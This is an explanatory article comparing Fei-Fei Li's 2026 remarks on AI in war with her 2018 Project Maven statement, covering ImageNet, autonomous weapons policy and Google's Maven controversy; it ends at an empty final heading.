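# Fei-Fei Li on AI in war: her 2026 remarks and her 2018 position

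## Who Fei-Fei Li is and what military AI means

Fei-Fei Li is a Chinese-born American computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with recognizing what is in a picture. Her best-known work is ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that helped set off the AI boom of the past decade and a half. She has been chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD since November 2026. That month, *Fortune* published remarks in which she told the writer Walter Isaacson that the tools people build have always been used in war, and that AI will be too. In 2018, while she was at Google, she had said that working to weaponize AI was against her principles. Catherina Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, called the new remarks a shift.

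### Li's career

Li spent most of her childhood in Chengdu, in southwestern China. She told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI* that her father emigrated when she was 12, and that she and her mother joined him in Parsippany, New Jersey, when she was 15. She spoke no English when she arrived. She loved physics and could name her favorite fighter jets, from the F-16 to the F-117. Money was short, and when her mother's health declined just as Li was starting at Princeton, the family opened a dry-cleaning shop. Li was the only one in the family who spoke English, so she answered the phones, handled inspections and did the billing between physics problem sets, according to Fortune (2025).

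Li earned her physics degree in 1999 and a doctorate in electrical engineering from the California Institute of Technology in 2005. According to her official profile, Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, she taught at Illinois and Princeton before joining Stanford in 2009, where she ran the AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. From January 2017 to September 2018 she was on sabbatical at Google, as a vice president and as chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organizations. During that time, Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI.

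Back at Stanford, she co-founded the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in 2019. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, a startup whose models generate and simulate three-dimensional environments, partly for training robots. AMD bought it for $8.2 billion in stock, and Li now reports to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

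### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

In the early 2000s, computer vision researchers kept designing new mathematical models for recognizing objects, with disappointing results. Li told Ferriss that she came to suspect that the models had too few examples to learn from. Caltech 101, a dataset she had helped build as a student, covered 101 kinds of object, and researchers commonly trained models on 15 to 30 pictures of each.

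ImageNet, which Li and her collaborators built mostly between 2007 and 2009, was larger by several orders of magnitude. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, gathered candidate pictures from the web, and paid online workers to check whether each picture showed what it was supposed to. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a paper Li co-wrote.

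The paper is about the annual contest that grew out of the collection. From 2010, the organizers published more than a million labeled training photographs in 1,000 categories and a separate set of unlabeled test photographs. Each team trained a program on the first set, ran it on the second and submitted its answers. A program could give five labels per photograph, and it made an error only if none of the five was correct.

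The best error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto reduced it to 16.4 percent, while the runner-up's rate was 26.2 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues call that year a "turning point", and later results support that description. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks, as the Toronto team had, and by 2014 the best error rate was 6.7 percent.

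Li counts her contribution, the ImageNet data, as one of three ingredients that made this possible, along with the neural network and the graphics chips (GPUs) that made it practical to train one so large.

### How a network learns to recognize objects

To a computer a photograph is a table of numbers, three for each dot of the picture, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns this table into a list of probabilities, one for each category. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. The Toronto network had 60 million of them. They start out random, so at first the answers are worthless. Training goes like this:

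1. The computer runs a labeled photograph, say of a fire truck, through the network. Suppose the network's output gives "fire truck" a probability of 0.2.
2. The training program works out a penalty. The usual formula is L = −ln(p), where p is the probability on the correct label. At p = 0.2 the penalty is 1.61. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.11, and at p = 1 it is zero.
3. For every parameter w, the program calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, meaning how fast the penalty would rise if that one parameter went up slightly. It then moves the parameter a small step the other way: the new w is the old w minus η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.
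4. It does the same with the next photographs, usually in small batches, and goes through the whole collection many times.
5. The researchers test the finished network on photographs that played no part in training. A network that had only memorized its examples would do badly here.

The convolutional networks that won in 2012 learn what a fire truck looks like through training, without anyone writing down a description. They slide small grids of parameters across the picture to find matches. After training, the early grids typically pick out edges and patches of color, and later ones pick out combinations of these, such as a wheel or a ladder.

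Object detection, which the contest added in 2013, is harder than naming what is in a picture. The program has to draw a box around every instance of 200 kinds of object. The organizers measured both how often a program missed an object that was there and how often it marked one that wasn't. On a battlefield, a program might overlook a rocket launcher or mark a farm truck as one. Progress was fast here too. On a combined score out of 100, the winning entry got 22.6 in 2013, and the best entry of 2014, which could use extra training data, got 43.9. By 2017 the top score was 73.13, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Object Detection in the Age of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018).

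With other pictures and labels, the same five steps can train a phone to find every photo of its owner's dog, a car to brake for cyclists, or a drone camera to pick out vehicles on a road instead of fire trucks. Russakovsky and colleagues list face recognition and autonomous driving among the neighboring areas that have their own contests. Engineers often take a network already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on a smaller set of pictures from the new setting, which works because edges and textures look much the same everywhere.

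ImageNet itself is not targeting software. Its photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and people mostly take such pictures from eye level. From a drone, a truck may look like a gray rectangle a few dozen pixels long, so a military user needs a lot of labeled drone footage to train a network to recognize trucks well. But the same training method works on drone footage, and a scientist who publishes a better method has no say in what others train it on.

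Li is a vision scientist, but interviewers also ask her about war. In *Fei-Fei Li*, an interview for *Scientific American*, she told Rachel Nuwer (2026) that AI has become "a social, political and geopolitical topic." She added that this can be disorienting for the scientists who work on it.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

**Military AI** is any use of AI by armed forces. Much of it has little to do with firing weapons, such as programs that translate intercepted radio traffic or predict which helicopter gearboxes will soon fail.

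A **decision-support system** suggests targets or actions to a person, who decides. For example, software might draw boxes around possible rocket launchers in drone video for an intelligence officer, who may order a strike, ask for a second look or do nothing.

Once activated, an **autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can work this way. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and fires, while a sailor watches and can shut it off.

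The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that governments have not agreed on a common definition of such weapons. The United States defines them in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. The current definition covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after activation. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023), so Phalanx qualifies even though a sailor can switch it off.

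Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the person's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI, as Phalanx was when it entered service in 1980, more than thirty years before the Toronto network. An army can also use the most advanced AI available without owning any autonomous weapons. People who argue about "AI in war" often confuse autonomous weapons with the military use of AI.

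They also tend to assume, wrongly, that US rules require a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. The phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, and the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published before the 2023 update. Developers of such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials unless an exemption applies. The 2023 version kept this approach. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that leaves much open to interpretation.

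This wording may change, because a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon.

**Human control** is the ability of a person to understand, approve and stop a use of force. Writers also use the phrases "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment". Some of these phrases describe what a machine allows and others describe military policy, but people use them interchangeably, a practice that Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes.

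The distinction matters because people can't tell how much control an operator has just by knowing the system's category. The officer with the drone video has full control if she can see the footage, knows why the software marked that particular truck, has twenty minutes to compare it with other intelligence, and can call off the strike until the last moment. If she has only fifteen seconds and a list of coordinates, she loses most of that control, even though the software is still a decision-support system and she still presses the button.

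Li used the phrase "weaponized AI" in 2017 and 2018 but didn't define it. It can reasonably be read as AI that is part of a weapon or helps to direct one. That would include an AI-guided missile but not the gearbox program. Software that analyzes drone footage, like Project Maven's, is harder to classify, because marking the trucks in a convoy can help an officer count them or bomb them.

### Predictions, commitments and judgments

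A chemist whose laboratory has discovered a powerful new explosive could make three kinds of statement about its military use. If she tells a reporter, "Armies will be using this within ten years," she is making a prediction, which events will prove right or wrong. If she says, "I won't work on bombs," she is making a personal commitment. Events can't refute it, but she can break it, and we can check by looking at what she works on. If she says that no university should take army money for such research, she is making a judgment about others. Testing that judgment means arguing about right and wrong, and about what would happen if universities followed her advice.

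She can hold all three views without contradicting herself. Many people expect something to happen, refuse to help with it and wish everyone else would refuse too. A reversal requires two opposed statements of the same kind, or a commitment followed by conduct that breaks it, as when the chemist takes a job designing warheads.

In practice, people often mix these kinds of claim. Listeners often take "it will happen anyway" to mean "so there is nothing wrong with helping". The second follows from the first only with a further premise, such as that one person's refusal changes nothing, or that it's better for one's own side to have the weapon first. Speakers don't always state such premises, and some may not have noticed that they need one.

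The dispute over Li's words depends on what kind of statement she made each time. If she was speaking only about her own work in 2018, and only about what armies will do in 2026, the two statements are consistent. Gioino's word "shift" is better supported if she was also judging what companies and engineers ought to do in either statement, or if she no longer holds to the commitment.

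## What Li told Walter Isaacson in 2026

Li made the remarks on *The Builders with Walter Isaacson*, a weekly podcast about the people behind AI. Isaacson, a history professor at Tulane University and former chief executive of CNN, is best known for his biographies of Steve Jobs, Albert Einstein and Elon Musk. The production company Kaleidoscope launched the show on October 14, 2026. Its press release, *Walter Isaacson's New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* (Podnews, 2026), lists Li among the guests, along with Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Both companies sell to the armed forces.

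On November 29, two days before Li's episode came out, *Fortune* published quotations from an exclusive clip of it. Nearly everything written about Li's "shift" is based on those quotations, so her exact words and the question she was answering both matter.

### Isaacson's question

Isaacson raised weapons in his introduction, which is included in TMTPost's Chinese translation of the interview, *“AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水*. He told listeners that the technology Li helped advance now unlocks phones but is also used in self-driving cars, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he asked who controls what these machines see and do. The link he drew between Li and autonomous weapons is loose, since ImageNet is not targeting software and some of these weapons use no neural network.

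In October Isaacson wrote a *New York Times* op-ed about the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace and the need for human control of AI, which he discussed on WNYC radio in *What Ada Lovelace Knew About AI*. A month later he told the economist Russ Roberts he was worried that AI's builders are putting their talent into autonomous agents that leave people out of the loop (Hoover Institution, *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson*, 2026).

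Gioino reports that Isaacson asked Li about the growing use of drones and autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine and Iran. He brought up Luckey, who argues that technology companies should work with the military. He then asked whether she thought the danger was "the use of this for the military" or tech people who say, "No, let's withdraw from serving national security purposes."

Isaacson's question is a good one for an interviewer because it's hard to dodge unnoticed, but it's also hard to answer as he worded it. "This" could mean drones, autonomous weapons or AI in general, and a person might fear autonomous weapons much more than drones. "Withdraw" could describe a scientist who turns down one project or a company that refuses every army contract. Someone who wants Ukraine to have AI-guided interceptors against Russian drones could also want engineers to refuse to write software that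 picks out people to kill. That person could not choose between Isaacson's two dangers.

### Li's answer

Gioino's article opens with Li's remarks about history. Isaacson's question comes several paragraphs later, followed by Li's refusal to choose. So it's unclear whether she talked about history in reply to this question and, if so, whether that was before or after she called the issue thorny.

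Li said, "The entire human history of war and peace uses tools," and listed stones, rocks, knives, fire, gunpowder and the airplane. She concluded, "I believe it will be using AI."

This is a very safe prediction, because armed forces were already using AI when she spoke, and Li had been at Google while the company worked on Project Maven. Read literally, it would be true if a single military supply office used a neural network to forecast its fuel needs. Her list can't support the much bolder prediction that armies will let machines choose and attack people on their own, because it names things armies have used but doesn't cover how they used them or what limits they accepted. Fire is on the list, for example, and a 1980 treaty protocol restricts the use of incendiary weapons near civilians.

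Li also left out poison gas and nuclear weapons, which people usually cite when arguing that governments can restrict a military technology. Perhaps she was listing only things that began as everyday tools or inventions. Knives and airplanes have peaceful uses, and in that respect AI is more like them than like nerve gas.

Li said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that "any tools we build will not enter the practice of defense and military."

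"Realistic" fits a prediction, since an unrealistic person has a false picture of what will happen. "Pragmatic" usually describes a way of acting, so Li may have been criticizing someone. If she said this right after Isaacson mentioned tech people who withdraw, she was probably criticizing them for acting on a fantasy. If she said it while musing about history, she may only have been restating her prediction.

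Even on the harsher reading, Li's sentence criticizes only people who think that refusing military work will keep AI out of war altogether. Many who refuse don't think that. An engineer can be sure that the Pentagon will get its software from somebody and still not want to write it.

In a remark that gets less attention, Li also said that "Human history is a history of war and peace," but also of science and technology, and of storytelling and art, all at the same time. She sounds more resigned than approving. She treats war here as a permanent part of human life and gives no reason for an engineer to take part in it or stay away.

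Li's argument also differs from one that people in the industry often make, that a rival will build the weapon if we don't. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of their conversation, Isaacson told Roberts that AI's builders feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. Li mentions neither a race nor a rival in her quoted remarks. She argues from thousands of years of human habit, so her argument would apply just as well if no country were trying to get ahead in AI.

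Li declined to pick a side on Isaacson's question. She called it a "very, very thorny issue" and a "very, very nuanced topic," and said, "I don't think there is a singular answer."

That could mean that the right answer depends on the weapon, the war and the kind of refusal, which would be a sensible reply given how much Isaacson's question covered. It could also mean that reasonable people disagree and she would rather not say where she stands. Somebody who believes the answer depends on the case can usually give an example, and in the published remarks Li doesn't give one. She could have said, for instance, that she would accept software that spots incoming missiles but not software that selects people as targets.

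She came closest to a position when she described what AI is for. "Sometimes we need that to defend peace," she said, then added, "Sometimes we need to control it so we don't actually hurt people unnecessarily." She hoped that most times "we use that to create a vibrant economy," and she called all this "the messy reality."

Li's remark that we sometimes need AI to defend peace is a judgment, and it is inconsistent with the view that all military AI is wrong. But she didn't say what kind of AI she had in mind. Radar software that distinguishes drones from geese would fit the remark. For someone who believes in deterrence, so would a fleet of autonomous attack drones that keeps an enemy from invading. Li may have meant either or both.

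Her remark about control is also a judgment, though a vaguer one. "Unnecessarily" implies that some harm may be necessary, which military lawyers assume and pacifists deny. "We" could be almost anyone, so the remark leaves open the question Isaacson asked in his introduction about who controls the machines. An officer controls AI when she calls off a strike after a second look at the video. A parliament controls it by banning a class of weapons, and a company by forbidding customers to use its model for targeting. These controls can conflict. An army that is happy to give its officers a veto may resent one held by a software company in California.

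Li was more specific about who should act in another 2026 interview, with the historian Stephen Kotkin. She discussed the danger of deepfakes and called on legal scholars, ethicists, policymakers and engineers to build defenses together, according to Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026). She didn't offer a detailed plan there either.

Li's remark about the economy expresses a hope and departs from Isaacson's subject. Together with her other two remarks, it suggests that she wants AI used mostly to make people better off and only occasionally in war. But armies can still use AI developed to make people better off, since the same trained network can sort parcels in a warehouse and supplies at a military depot.

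Li predicted what will be used in war, and said in general terms that AI is sometimes needed for defense and that someone should control it. She made no personal commitment. In the published remarks she doesn't endorse autonomous weapons, offer to work on them, or propose a rule for them. She also doesn't repeat or take back what she said in 2018 about her own work.

### The rest of the conversation

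Li's answer on war seems consistent with other parts of the interview. Isaacson asked her whether America was turning from a nation of risk-takers into one that shuts out immigrants and trusts rules too much. In TMTPost's translation, Li replied that the power of technology is a double-edged sword, and that some regulation and guardrails are at least meant to protect people. She said that how to regulate in a balanced way was too complicated to settle in a few words. She also warned against calling AI either a pure utopia or the end of the world.

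She gave nearly the same answer about war, saying that the technology helps and harms, some control is right, and the details are difficult. She seems to talk this way about AI policy in general, at least in public, which makes it less likely that she was hiding a firm view on weapons in particular.

It also raises a small doubt about Gioino's article, where Gioino introduces the remarks on peace, harm and the economy by saying that Li described AI as a double-edged sword. She may have used the phrase twice, or Gioino may have carried it over from the exchange about regulation. This matters only because the meaning of "that" and "it" in those remarks depends on what came before. If "that" meant AI, Li was saying we sometimes need AI to defend peace. If it meant autonomous weapons, which Isaacson had just mentioned, she was making a much stronger claim. The reference to the economy makes AI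 the more likely meaning, since autonomous weapons are an unlikely basis for a vibrant economy.

Li was less fatalistic about jobs. TMTPost reports that when the conversation turned to fears of mass unemployment, she stressed that technology is not destiny and that humans are responsible for keeping AI centered on people. This is compatible with her view of war, where she was certain only that armies would use AI. Her remark about control makes sense only if people can still decide how armies use it.

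### How *Fortune* presented the remarks

The headline on Gioino's article says that Li once said weaponizing AI went against her principles, and now says war will use it. Both statements are true, but "now" suggests that she changed her mind, even though the first is about her own work and the second is about what armies do. Gioino then says outright that Li's comments "mark a shift," but whether they do depends on what she meant in 2018.

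The photo caption is worse. It says Li "once was against AI in defense, but said it's now inevitable." In 2018 she spoke of weaponizing AI, which is narrower than AI in defense. "Inevitable" is *Fortune*'s word and appears in none of the quotations. It is a reasonable summary of her view that AI will enter war in some form, but next to "once was against" it makes her sound as if she has given up an objection. "Now" is also inaccurate, because her point was that war has always worked this way.

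Gioino is more careful further down in the article, quoting Isaacson's question in full and writing, both in the text and in a subheading, that Li declined to take a side. Readers who reach the middle get a much better idea of what Li said than those who see only the headline and the photo.

TMTPost's editors, by contrast, left war out of the five highlights at the top of their translation, published on December 5. They chose spatial intelligence, robots, the lesson of ImageNet, human-centered AI and Li's advice on choosing goals. TMTPost covers technology and business, so its readers may care more about robots, but war was also a small part of a long conversation. No named person or other outlet appears to have responded publicly to the war remarks by December 5.

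### When the two spoke

Gioino notes that the comments "arrive as she takes on a major corporate role" at AMD. That was true when *Fortune* published them, but Li may not have had the job, or known she would get it, when she spoke with Isaacson. AMD announced on September 28 that it would buy World Labs and closed the deal on November 16.

The best clue to the recording date is the October 14 press release, in which Kaleidoscope said that the series "includes conversations with" Li and the other guests. If that was literally true, she had recorded hers by then, a month before she joined AMD. But producers also advertise guests who have agreed to appear and haven't yet recorded. The show was still recording that week, since WNYC advertised a live taping with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for October 12.

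Isaacson's introduction describes Li as a co-founder of Stanford's institute and doesn't mention AMD. That omission would be odd if he had recorded the introduction in late November, but it is little evidence for or against a recording in September or October. The Hoover Institution's web page for her talk with Kotkin, *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence*, went up on October 21, more than three weeks after AMD's announcement, and it also identifies her by her roles at Stanford and World Labs.

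The publication dates of Li's other interviews from that autumn can be misleading. Kotkin recorded his at the World Labs office in San Francisco before AMD announced the deal, according to Huxiu. On October 11 the Chinese news site ifeng ran an interview from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, under a headline that presented it as the first public statement by "AMD's Fei-Fei Li." But according to the article, *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she gave the interview before the acquisition.

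Li's remarks were therefore probably recorded before mid-October. If so, she was still running a startup when she talked about stones and gunpowder, though she may well have been negotiating its sale. Either way, the article's date is not evidence that her new job changed her views on war.

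## Li's 2017 emails and 2018 statement on Project Maven

The record of Li's views on military AI in 2018 is short, and all of it arose from Google's work on Project Maven. She emailed a few sentences to colleagues in September 2017, while Google was trying to win the work, and reporters obtained them the following spring. She gave two more sentences to *The New York Times* in May 2018, when thousands of Google employees were trying to end the work.

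### What the Pentagon asked for

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on April 26, 2017 with a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He wanted the military to use AI much more and move much faster. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State.

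Analysts watched the video, wrote down what they saw, such as a white pickup stopping outside a certain building, and passed it on to whoever needed to know. Robert Work asked for software that would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert the analyst. The team would organize people to label footage, buy or develop the algorithms, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Developing algorithms from labeled images was the standard method in Li's field, which used photographs from Flickr instead of drone video.

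Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, explained the plan at a conference in July 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The military had millions of hours of video, and he hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. The software would look for 38 classes of object. Cukor called commercially available computer vision "stunning" and credited researchers at several universities, including Stanford, where Li still directed the AI laboratory. But he said the Pentagon had to work with companies because nobody sold a finished system that did what it needed.

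Cukor also told the audience that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon, because its purpose was to complement the human operator. But he said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects."

### The contract

Google won its share of the Project Maven work in September 2017. It worked through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia that held the Pentagon's contract. Fang (2018) reported in *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project* that this arrangement obscured Google's role from the public.

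The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an email in which Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, summarized the deal for colleagues. She described a five-month race among "AI heavyweights" and valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, later told employees that the contract was for only $9 million. A Google spokeswoman declined to discuss the emails.

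Black also told colleagues to expect a budget of $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, 25 times the $10 million a year from the first contract. Her wording could also mean the Pentagon's budget for the entire program, which Google would have had to share with other contractors.

Google's sales team was interested in business larger than Maven. Black linked the project to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud, apparently referring to JEDI, a ten-year contract worth $10 billion. The Pentagon was also fast-tracking Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless."

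### Li's emails of September 2017

Black's summary was part of an email discussion about whether and how to announce the deal. Participants included Li, members of the communications team, and Scott Frohman, Google's head of defense and intelligence sales. According to Business Insider, Li sent her advice to Frohman. The *Times*, The Intercept and Gizmodo each published extracts from what she wrote. These overlap, so they may all come from one email, which Quartz dates to September 24.

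In the extract that SiliconANGLE (2018) took from Gizmodo, Li wrote enthusiastically that it was "so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN" and that it "would be a great win." She thought Google should publicize its work with the Pentagon from a "vanilla cloud technology angle," focusing on storage, networks and security, and avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI."

Li explained that weaponized AI was "probably one of the most sensitized topics of AI" and would be "red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google." She mentioned Elon Musk's comment about AI causing a third world war and noted that Google was already facing privacy issues. She didn't know what would happen if reporters picked up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons" or supplying AI for the arms industry's weapons. She and Greene had been talking about "Humanistic AI" for business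 customers, and she wrote that she would be "super careful to protect these very positive images."

In the published extracts, Li warns about publicity and asks only for a different announcement. She does not ask colleagues to turn the contract down or limit it, for instance by forbidding the Pentagon to use the software in planning strikes, as someone who objected to the work itself would. She states no principle in the email, although Business Insider wrote that she "doubled down on her email" when she later spoke of her principles.

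She may still have had moral doubts, though people don't usually call a contract a great win if they have serious doubts about it. Frohman's group was discussing publicity, so she would naturally have written about that, and people with qualms about a contract often talk about the company's reputation because they expect executives to listen. The employees who protested in 2018 also used this argument, warning that Maven could "irreparably damage Google's brand," according to Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. But they also wrote that Google shouldn't be in the business of war, and Li wrote nothing like that in the published extracts.

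Li's advice would also have misled the public. The Pentagon wanted computer vision, as Li knew, though cloud services may have been part of the deal. Following her advice would have made the story she feared more damaging, because reporters could have added that Google had disguised an AI project as data storage. Black expected Google's involvement to "eventually get out" and asked whether it would be best to release the news "on our terms." Google announced nothing, and the story broke in March 2018.

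### What Google built, and "non-offensive" use

The first report, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (March 6), quoted a Google spokesperson who said that the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" to help recognize objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free software library for building neural networks, and its APIs are the commands programmers use to work with it. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non ..." Greene told employees that it was "not for lethal purposes."

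Google had a reasonable argument for its work on Project Maven. The software marked objects on a screen for a person to check, and it did not fly the drone or fire weapons. Anyone, including the Pentagon, could download much of the code for free.

The $15 million contract gave the Pentagon more than free software. Google's engineers also worked with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, according to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained. In October 2017 a team from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing the software in June 2018. The engineers planned to begin with detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects, and they were already considering "more challenging use-cases." Google also pitched a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool, Quartz reported, citing Gizmodo. It would have let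 users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city.

Critics tied all this to drone strikes. The Pentagon had asked bidders to help analysts interpret drone images so that it could "better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State," as The Intercept (2018) put it. Some of the other evidence was weaker. SiliconANGLE contrasted Google's word "nonoffensive" with a supposed Pentagon statement that it would soon be "winning wars with computer algorithms." That phrase comes from the Pentagon's article about the July conference, where it only names a topic officials discussed.

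An officer can use software that marks trucks to count them or to bomb them. Google mostly described what the program did, while its critics described what the military would do with the results. But "for non-offensive uses only" is a claim about what the military would do, and the spokesperson mentioned nothing in the contract that would keep the results out of strike planning. Work had set up Maven to support a campaign that relied heavily on airstrikes, so the critics were more convincing on this point.

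It is less clear whether Google's own software ever contributed to a strike. The military had reportedly been using Maven technology against the Islamic State since December 2017, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from intelligence users. But Google's testing at Beale wasn't due to start until June 2018, so other companies probably made the tools the military used that winter.

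### The protest

Google employees learned about the project from an internal mailing list in late February 2018, about a week before the press did. By early April more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and by the end of May about 4,000 had. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They also mentioned "growing fears of biased and weaponized AI," in a passage Wilkins quotes in *Futurism*.

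About a dozen employees resigned, according to most reports. Only Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported "dozens." One departing engineer started a petition to name a conference room after Clara Immerwahr, according to Business Insider. Immerwahr, a chemist in Germany, had objected to scientists' part in the First World War and took her own life in 1915.

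Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told employees that it would be better for the world if militaries worked with Google rather than only with traditional defense contractors. Aaron Pressman of *Fortune* called this a rationalization that could justify almost any unethical or risky decision. Pressman was too harsh, because Brin's claim can be tested. It holds if Google would have built a more accurate system than its rivals or insisted on stricter limits, but not if the Pentagon would have used Google's software and a rival's in the same way. Li doesn't make this argument in her published remarks from the time.

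In May, academics outside Google addressed a letter to four of its executives: Larry Page, Pichai, Greene and Li. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) hosted it as *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. It had more than 90 signatures when it was published, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and 1,179 by June 25. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and computer scientists from Li's university, including Terry Winograd and James Landay.

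The academics asked Google to end the Maven contract, promise not to develop military technologies, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. They made two arguments, one about killing that was already happening and another that was a prediction.

They argued first that Google was becoming implicated in targeted killings, including "signature strikes," in which the military attacks people because of patterns in their behavior seen from the air rather than anything they are known to have done. More accurate software would not fix this, they wrote. Even if a program correctly marks four men and a truck, an officer can wrongly conclude that the men are militants. Lucy Suchman, who helped write the letter, said her greatest concern was more "profiling and guilt by association" in the US drone program, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With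 Military*.

The academics also predicted that commanders would come to trust the software and be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones, and the academics saw "just a short step" from there to drones that kill without human supervision. That step is longer than they made it sound, because marking trucks in images is different from deciding which one to attack, and a Pentagon directive required a senior review before anyone developed such a weapon. But the argument about targeted killing would apply even if a person approved every strike.

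### Li's statement to *The New York Times*

At the end of May, the *Times* published a long report on the dispute that quoted Li's "red meat" email. The newspaper also printed a statement from her, which Business Insider reproduced.

Li said, "I believe in human-centered AI to benefit people in positive and benevolent ways." She added that it was "deeply against my principles to work on any project that I think is to ..."

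People who quote the statement often leave out the first sentence, which is about the purpose of AI in general. It is too vague to reveal much about her view of war, since both a pacifist and a supporter of missile defense can believe in AI that benefits people. The sentence seems to be more than branding, though it resembles the "Humanistic AI" theme whose image Li had wanted to protect eight months earlier. In 2019 she helped found an institute for human-centered AI, and she put a good part of her career into it.

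In the second sentence, Li says only what she herself won't work on. She doesn't say that Google should drop the contract or that other engineers should refuse military work. She rules out projects that she thinks are "to weaponize AI," which seems to refer to a project's purpose. A project with some other purpose might fall outside her commitment even if an army later used the results to aim a missile.

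She didn't say whether Maven was such a project. Many readers would have assumed she meant it was, since she was speaking during a dispute about Maven and the protesters had also written about "weaponized AI." Readers had also seen only the part of her email in which she sounded nervous. Gizmodo published the part about a "great win" on June 1, a couple of days after her statement appeared.

### Google's decision and its AI principles

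Also on June 1, Greene told her staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She added that Google had always described it as an 18-month contract. That was accurate, but Black's email shows that the sales team had hoped for much more, so the Pentagon probably lost a supplier because of the protest. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, suggests that Google's employees have far less leverage today.

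The decision was narrower than the protesters wanted. Google kept working on Maven for another nine months, and it didn't promise to refuse other military AI contracts, as The Intercept reported the same day. Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI. When the work ended in 2019, another vendor took over, and a Google executive told employees that the company's internal ethics reviewers had approved it, according to The Intercept (2019).

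On June 7, Google published seven principles for its AI work and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people," and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms." Google said it would continue to work with the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

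It's hard to tell whether these rules would have excluded Maven. Google could have said that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts time, and that it didn't "directly" facilitate injury because an analyst and an officer stood between the software and any injury. A critic could have replied that the Pentagon wanted to save that time to find people to bomb. Google didn't define "directly" and left the judgment to its own reviewers. It said they would consider whether the company was offering a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, which would have counted against Maven because the engineers were working closely with the Air Force.

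### Did Li think Maven weaponized AI?

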